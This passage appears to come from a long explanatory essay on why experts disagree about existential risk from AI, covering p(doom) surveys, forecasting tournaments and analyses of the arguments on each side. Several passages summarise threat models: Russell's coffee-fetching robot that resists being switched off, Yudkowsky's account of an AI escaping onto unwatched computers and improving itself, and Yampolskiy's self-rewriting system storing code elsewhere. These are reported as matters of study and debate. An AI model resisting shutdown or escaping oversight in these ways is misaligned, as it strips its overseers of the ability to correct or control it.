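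Wording made a much bigger difference elsewhere in the survey. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others did. Even so, a researcher's "5%" seems to mean more than "very small". AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that a person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. The many answers of 10% or more also fit this view.

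Journalists mostly reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the survey questions also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey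 but regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it might happen.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the fourth question. The other three mention only "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems, and they produced higher means. So the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, although the fourth question was also the only one that made people divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and that complaint is harder to answer. The survey was designed to find out how worried researchers are, few of them had to give reasons, and nothing in the results suggests that most did such an analysis.

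Only 15% of the researchers invited took the survey, so critics also suspect that worried people were keener to reply. AI Impacts has several answers to this:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks, and the organisers paid people to respond.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.
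- Respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought also had a median of 5%.

The last of these is the best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. It also weakens the case for treating that figure as expert opinion, because some of these people chose an option that gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example, and they still had the same median as everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many skilled AI researchers have had little contact with the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to reduce worry, though people who already worry also have more reason to think about it.

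Katja Grace, who leads the survey, makes the modest claim that it shows some people who work in AI take existential risk seriously, which people used to deny. It hardly matters for that claim whether the true median is 3% or 10%.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the first question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a median can jump from one to the next when a fairly small share of people change their answers. The smaller rise in the mean suggests a gentler shift. Few of the 1,580 respondents in the analysis are likely to work at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The answers also predate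 the events of 2025 and 2026.

A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concluded from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

Surveys that ask a different question get results that seem to conflict with these. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. The results are compatible because a person can see a 10% chance of catastrophe over some unstated period and still worry more about fraud this year. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

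The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts a more precise question than most, specifying both the event (extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future) and the deadline (2050). According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. So at least some of the disagreement remains when everyone is answering the same question.

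*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of the 2023 questions. Their median answer matched the researchers' median in the latest survey. This is weak support for 10%, because the models learned from text that includes the surveys and many articles about them.

### Belief and plausibility

A single percentage also leaves out how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report two further numbers, called belief and plausibility. His proposal adapts a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

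He explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides alone, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. You can be sure of only one star among the six sides, so your belief is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

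For a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% into three parts: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

- belief = C
- plausibility = 1 − N, which is the same as C + I
- probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose two experts, Ines and Duncan, each tell Maureen and Pavel's committee that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Ines has years of relevant test results and thinks she is missing only a tenth of what she would need to know. Duncan has read one theoretical paper and thinks he is missing 99% of what he would need.

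| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.90 = 10% | 9% | 19% |
| Duncan | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.001 / 0.010 = 10% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

Ines has strong evidence, most of it against a catastrophe. Duncan has almost no evidence in either direction, so he can't rule much out. One more study would hardly change Ines's figure but could easily move Duncan's to 1% or 60%. The committee might reasonably treat her 10% as a known risk and weigh it against the cost of the licensing bill. If it had only Duncan's estimate, it would have a good reason to pay for research first, or to be cautious until the results came in.

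Lohn also applies this to the dispute between the two camps. In one study, a concerned group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. He shows that both groups could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would divide their 100% into 0.05% for catastrophe, 49.95% against it and 50% unknown, and the concerned group would divide theirs into 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. They would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. The example shows only that this is possible, and Lohn thinks, judging by the groups' actual arguments, that their beliefs in catastrophe differ as well. Still, the example suggests asking sceptics why they are so sure that things will be fine, which people seldom do when they are discussing the evidence for danger.

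The method is awkward in how it handles ignorance. Its formula for probability divides the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, which is one to nine for both experts. If the committee split it evenly instead, Ines's probability would be 14% and Duncan's about 50%, so his "10%" was mostly a product of the formula. The method is more awkward still when it combines experts. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest is ignorance for both, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule makes it 4.2%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also accepts that belief and plausibility are as hard to estimate as probability, and that analysts have had less practice with them.

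It is also strange to ask anyone for I, since they would have to know how much they don't know. And a headline that gave the plausibility of extinction as 99% would terrify readers who took "plausibility" in its everyday sense. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that this will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The public would probably get more from the answers to those two questions, which experts can give in words.

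### Guesses in numbers and guesses in words

Some critics think people should stop taking these percentages seriously at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that p(doom) serves mainly to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They reposted the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that most probabilities people encounter come from a tested method, such as the records behind an insurance premium, so people trust a number more than an opinion, even when the number is only an opinion. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They want policymakers to ask for it here too, because a government that restricts what people may build has to justify the restriction, and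 it can't do that by saying that an expert estimated the risk at 10%.

They approve of forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty. Narayanan even advises a panel that makes AI forecasts. The newsletter Big Technology goes further and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that "we are clueless". Hinton comes close to agreeing. According to Harford, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and then said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

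The usual reply is that putting a forecast in words involves the same guess but makes it harder to see. Maureen and Pavel could both truthfully tell voters that a catastrophe is "unlikely" without revealing that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Even researchers might misread Pavel, because one question in the 2023 survey defined "unlikely" as 10 to 40%. Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with noticing that experts who make vague forecasts rarely have to answer for them. If someone says that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, no later event can prove them wrong. AI Impacts adds that governments can't avoid guessing, since a decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on a view of how dangerous it is.

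This reply is good but incomplete, because a probability of extinction can't be checked either. Tetlock's remedy is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but as Harford points out, that is little use when the event would kill everyone. Forecasters can, however, check predictions of smaller disasters. Tetlock is involved in a project in which AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, starting with those that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds. Some of these may happen, and would show whether the forecasts deserve any trust. The systems currently estimate the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on small disasters wouldn't prove that they are right about large ones, which might have quite different causes.

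Mistakes are also easier to notice in numbers than in words. In the 2023 survey, researchers rated the loss of control as more probable than all AI catastrophes combined. Probably nobody would have noticed this inconsistency if the survey had asked them to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A number can also be an honest statement of personal confidence without being a measurement. *We’re all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, accepts percentages as long as everyone understands them this way and doesn't treat them like the odds in a lottery.

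Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most audiences don't understand this, and "more than 10%" reached millions of readers with no evidence attached. But their argument doesn't favour the sceptics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yann LeCun's estimate at below 0.01% and Yudkowsky's at above 95%, and no tested method produced either, so someone who dismisses the high number as guesswork has the same reason to dismiss the low one.

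## Whether the two sides disagree about words, facts, causes or values

Suppose Maureen and Pavel drop their numbers and give reasons instead. Maureen says humans will lose control of AI, and Pavel says they won't. Some of their disagreement may be about the word "control" rather than the future. If Maureen means that nobody can guarantee AI will always obey, and Pavel means that engineers will be able to fix whatever goes wrong, both could be right.

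### Disputes about a word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute ends once they separate the two meanings.

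Real disputes are usually harder to classify, partly because people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers suggests a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word which the two sides still disagree about, and which was part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

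One way to test whether a dispute is only about words is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Doing this may end an argument between two astronomers about whether Pluto is a planet. Two philosophers who stop saying "free will" may still disagree about whether people are morally responsible for what they do. The result depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. The test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned it would still have moral disagreements but couldn't state them.

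Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute really is merely verbal, the right thing to do is declare it over. That is good advice for people who want to know what AI will do, but it is less useful to legislators, as Chalmers recognises, because the meaning of a word in a law has consequences. If Maureen's bill required a licence for "AGI", someone would have to decide which systems count.

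### What remains without the word "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do anything a human mind can. In December 2025 LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, and Musk sided with Hassabis.

LeCun objected that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said humans are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that it is amazing humans invented chess at all. But he accepted that any finite system has to specialise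 to some degree.

If both men had to stop saying "general intelligence", they would have much less to argue about. They agree that machines play chess better than people do. They may still disagree about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, but the danger from AI doesn't seem to depend on the answer. LeCun even accepts the prediction that matters most. He wrote in his slides that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that reproduces the slides, points out that most people would call that AGI. One commenter thinks it would be reasonable to dislike the term, but accuses LeCun of redefining it to dismiss anyone who uses it.

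LeCun and Hassabis do still disagree about timing and method, though less sharply than their exchange suggests. LeCun called forecasts of AGI within a year or two "complete delusion", and he thinks language models won't lead there. A month later Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and said it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, who appeared with Hassabis at Davos, expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Hassabis may have been closer to LeCun than to Amodei on whether today's methods are enough.

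The term "AGI" can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Altman has said that we are already starting to move past AGI. Two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore expect quite different machines, and a survey that doesn't define the term will count them as agreeing.

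The statistician Michael Jordan, who dislikes the term AGI, said at a conference covered by HEC Paris that people would be having "a much more sober conversation" if the field had kept the name "machine learning". He may be right, but a calmer name wouldn't remove the argument for concern. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have also quarrelled over the word "intelligence", though Good's argument about an intelligence explosion works just as well with "programming skill" in its place. A sceptic can still reply that each improvement may be harder than the last, and that reply doesn't need the word either.

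### How to extract premises from 493 podcast episodes

Chalmers's test examines one dispute at a time, and the people involved have to cooperate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement across hundreds of interviews without asking the speakers anything. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026, in which the host talks to researchers, executives and others, typically for two or three hours.

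They sort premises into five types:

- **Factual:** what is or was the case. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, assumes that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- **Forecast:** what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- **Causal:** what leads to what. LeCun thinks that a personal AI assistant will block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate its owner.
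- **Definitional:** what a word covers. Andreessen counts claims that nobody can test as religious speculation, not science.
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad. The investor Ray Dalio treats inequality of education as a serious harm.

A conclusion and its premises form a reasoning chain. Speakers leave out steps that seem obvious to them, so the researchers had language models fill in the gaps, assuming the speaker meant to be coherent. For example, LeCun's argument about the personal assistant also seems to assume that the assistant will stay loyal to its owner.

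The language models did almost all of the work, in five steps:

1. They summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and left out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately extracted the conclusions and premises from each summary, labelled the type of every premise, and marked whether the guest had stated it. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions and produced a final one.
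3. The models labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on its topic. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, unless both came from the same person.
4. For each pair, the models asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other.
5. They separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled a root.

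The result was 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, usually with four to seven premises each. In 76% of cases, the argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts, but left out 40% of their definitions and 42% of their value judgements. So a listener usually hears what a speaker expects to happen, but often has to guess what the speaker means by a key word or why the outcome would be bad. Misunderstandings seem most likely to start with these unstated definitions and value judgements.

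Two doctoral students checked the extraction by writing their own chains for 30 summaries and then examining the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. With an earlier version of the system, one or both had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains.

This is good evidence that the models can read a summary. But models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't compare the chains with the interviews. The researchers also don't report a similar human check of the later steps, where the models decide whether two premises contradict each other. On existential risk, the two models, working separately, both found the conflict in 74% of cases, but they also agreed on exactly which premises were responsible in only 60%.

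### What divides each debate

Koçak and colleagues compared three debates about AI: whether it threatens human survival, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. They found that opposed conclusions on existential risk usually conflict. One person could not have held both conclusions in 82% of 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 26% of 1,030 pairs on relationships. For example, someone can believe that AI companions comfort lonely people and also that they will disrupt some marriages, but it's much harder to believe both that AI will probably escape human control and that the danger is imaginary.

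The table shows which types of premise were at the root of the disagreements. The figures in brackets show how common each type was among all the premises in the arguments. If disagreement were equally likely to arise over any premise, the two figures in each cell would be about the same.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
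| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (4%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk concern causes or forecasts. Few concern definitions, which suggests that people who disagree about extinction mostly aren't just using words differently. After accounting for topic, guests on the two sides rely on a similar mix of premise types, so these interviews don't support the idea that one side argues from facts and the other from feelings.

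The two sides disagree about causes mainly over whether AI does what its designers intend. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists answer that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that a machine designed by people will lack the drives evolution gave animals.

The jobs debate depends much more on forecasts, especially on whether new jobs will replace the old ones as they did after earlier inventions. But individual disputes can differ considerably from the average. Altman and Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and what a society owes to people who lose out from a change that benefits most others.

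Values matter more in the debate over relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion Replika, cites measurements in which 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute this figure but thinks contact with real people is better, so more measurements of the same kind wouldn't change his mind. However, this debate includes only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the greater role of values and definitions could be due to chance.

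Facts account for fewer disagreements over existential risk than their share of the premises would predict, but they still account for nearly a fifth, more than values do. This count may understate factual disagreement, because two chains can avoid contradiction when the speakers discuss different facts. For example, LeCun argues that language models give little extra help to someone building a biological weapon. Yampolskiy's chain doesn't mention biological weapons, so comparing the two chains can't show whether he disagrees.

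The same objection applies to values, which speakers often leave unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values. They also reply that a separate project, in which experts argued with each other for months, likewise traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts. The second reply is better, because a model will probably fill in a missing value judgement with something uncontroversial, such as "extinction is bad", and miss the one that people would dispute.

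### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The researchers' main example compares LeCun with Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. The two men gave separate interviews, so neither was answering the other.

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can manage them. He expects engineers to start with a system as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they build smarter ones. Jet engines became safe this way, through decades of adjustment and without a general theory of safety. He argues that many groups will be building AI, so if one system goes rogue, people can use others against it. He also sees no reason for anyone to give AI social animals' desire to dominate.

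Yampolskiy concludes that permanently controlling a superintelligence is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. Mathematical checks can never give complete certainty, least of all about a system that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. People can recover from mistakes in most software, but not from one that causes extinction.

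The models found seven contradictions between these arguments, three of them roots:

- **A forecast:** will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **A causal question:** could well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **A factual question:** does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a danger that allows no second chance?

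The other four contradictions all depend on the forecast of how AI will develop. For example, LeCun's comparison with jet engines conflicts with Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion, but settling the forecast would supposedly show which comparison is better.

The analysis makes the dispute much clearer, but it probably counts too many root disagreements. The second and third both set LeCun's optimism against Yampolskiy's premise that humanity gets no second chance. The disagreement over the forecast is also smaller than it looks, because Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves could come true gradually. The most important question is probably whether people could recover from the first really serious failure.

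Chalmers recommends replacing a contested word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. Control-1 could mean that people can correct failures when they happen, and control-2 a guarantee that no serious failure will ever happen. LeCun doesn't claim control-2. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have. He could therefore agree with Yampolskiy that a guarantee is impossible and still call the risk manageable, so that part of their dispute is verbal. But they would still disagree about the important part, whether control-1 is enough, because Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could leave nobody to correct it.

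Koçak and colleagues say that this is not a clash of values, since both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Both surely do, but neither of the published chains contains a value judgement, and people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Yampolskiy's argument seems to depend on an unstated premise that anything less than a guarantee is too dangerous, while LeCun seems content with the standard that people apply to aircraft. Even if Maureen accepted Pavel's 0.2%, she might think a one-in-500 chance of extinction was far too high, while Pavel might think the medical benefits were worth the risk.

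Other disputes don't fit the five types well. Andreessen objects that the arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky describes how an AI could find security flaws, escape onto computers that nobody is watching closely, and improve itself there. Koçak and colleagues classify the roots of this dispute as factual and causal, but acknowledge that it is partly about what counts as evidence. They suggest that such disagreements may need their own category.

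The type of disagreement matters because each type calls for a different remedy. People can settle some disagreements about forecasts by waiting, and some about causes by running experiments. Those who disagree about definitions need someone to explain what each side means, and those who disagree about values may have to bargain. If LeCun is right that AI will develop gradually, that should become visible before any catastrophe. Whether people could recover from a catastrophe is harder to test, because they can only practise on failures small enough to survive.

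All of this evidence comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk were made from only 193 conclusions, though the margins of error allow for this. The researchers analysed only what people said in public, which may differ from what convinced them. For example, an executive who fears regulation, or a researcher who first became worried after reading a novel, would probably give other reasons in an interview.

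### Experts who don't know the argument

Unlike LeCun and Yampolskiy, many AI researchers haven't spent years arguing about AI risk, and some may dismiss the danger without having heard the case for it. Severin Field examined this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning.

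One of the ideas he asked about was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains it with a robot told to fetch coffee. If the robot works out that it can't fetch the coffee when it's switched off, it has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct or a desire for power. If the argument is right, LeCun's point that nobody will give AI a desire to dominate is less reassuring, because a system could resist its owners without one.

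Of the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low. More of the experts, 47%, were familiar with the AI alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

Field also asked the experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This split resembles the division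 in the podcast interviews over whether AI will do what its designers intend, though Field used a completely different method.

The clusters are patterns in the answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

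Experts who were less concerned tended to know less about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, citing his survey as showing that expert disagreement comes partly from differences in exposure to these ideas.

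The survey can't show that people disagree about AI risk because some know less about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the subject is science fiction probably won't read much about it.

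A few respondents may also have had a large effect. About 9% worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's survey. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers know the terms because of their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. Ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce much of the correlation between knowledge and concern, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

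Field did include a randomised test, in which each participant read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity causes low concern, the people who read the warnings should have become more worried than those who read the magazine article. Field found a slight rise in concern overall, but no clear effect of any text. Only 87 people reached this stage, roughly 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes. Field could easily have missed a small effect, and a course lasting several weeks might have had a much bigger one.

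Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity is at most a small part of the explanation. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else. In Field's own survey, most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so people can reach or reject the idea without knowing the term.

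Some sceptics also know the argument very well. In a public exchange in 2019, partly reproduced on the French site Parlons Futur, Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's coffee example. LeCun immediately named instrumental convergence and restated the argument himself. According to a later critique, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the exchange didn't significantly change people's minds. The reviewer often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air" on both sides.

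Field's suggestion is a version of the deficit model. His survey also contains about equally weak evidence for the sceptics' version, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts.

When Field asked experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that people can turn AI systems off if they misbehave, and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. Other experts hold each of these beliefs after careful thought. In experiments that brought the two sides together, people who learned to state their opponents' views accurately hardly moved towards them, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the main problem.

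## Two experiments in which experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, twice tested whether months of paid, moderated discussion would bring the two sides closer, as it should if misunderstanding keeps them apart. Neither project narrowed the gap much. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other about dangers to humanity. In 2023, it had 22 people with opposed views debate only AI for eight weeks.

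### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, and 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years and others about 2100. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general.

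The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only forecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so nobody gained by talking a teammate into a worse answer. Because accuracy can be checked within a year or so for a question about next year, but not yet for extinction by 2100, the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts.

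The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also estimated higher risks than superforecasters from nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI, and months of teamwork hardly changed it.

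The two groups were closer on the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The organisers later noticed that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The organisers suspected that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they can't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The same suspicion should apply to a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, since nobody will check that forecast before 2100 either.

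In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run both projects, says the institute published both sets of numbers to show people's starting points, even though both groups might be wrong.

Critics had other explanations for why participants' views barely changed. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that two months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was too little. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers describe some of the experts as well-published AI researchers. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that discussion within teams declined over the months.

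The organisers' recruitment gives some support to the complaint about expertise. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's online forum, invited anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. People who saw it there were likely to care about the subject already, but they may not have known much about machine learning.

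### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The second project was partly an answer to these critics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran through April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The researchers chose 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Most came through recommendations, many from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The researchers expected all 11 to put the chance above 10%, but two put it at 9% and 4%.

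The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

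All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have counted.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
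|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median concerned participant's estimate started at 250 times the median sceptic's and finished at about 170 times. The debate explains little of even this small convergence. In a group of 11, the median is one person's forecast, and the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% matches the change made by a single participant, who said that people had reacted to AI more seriously than expected in recent months.

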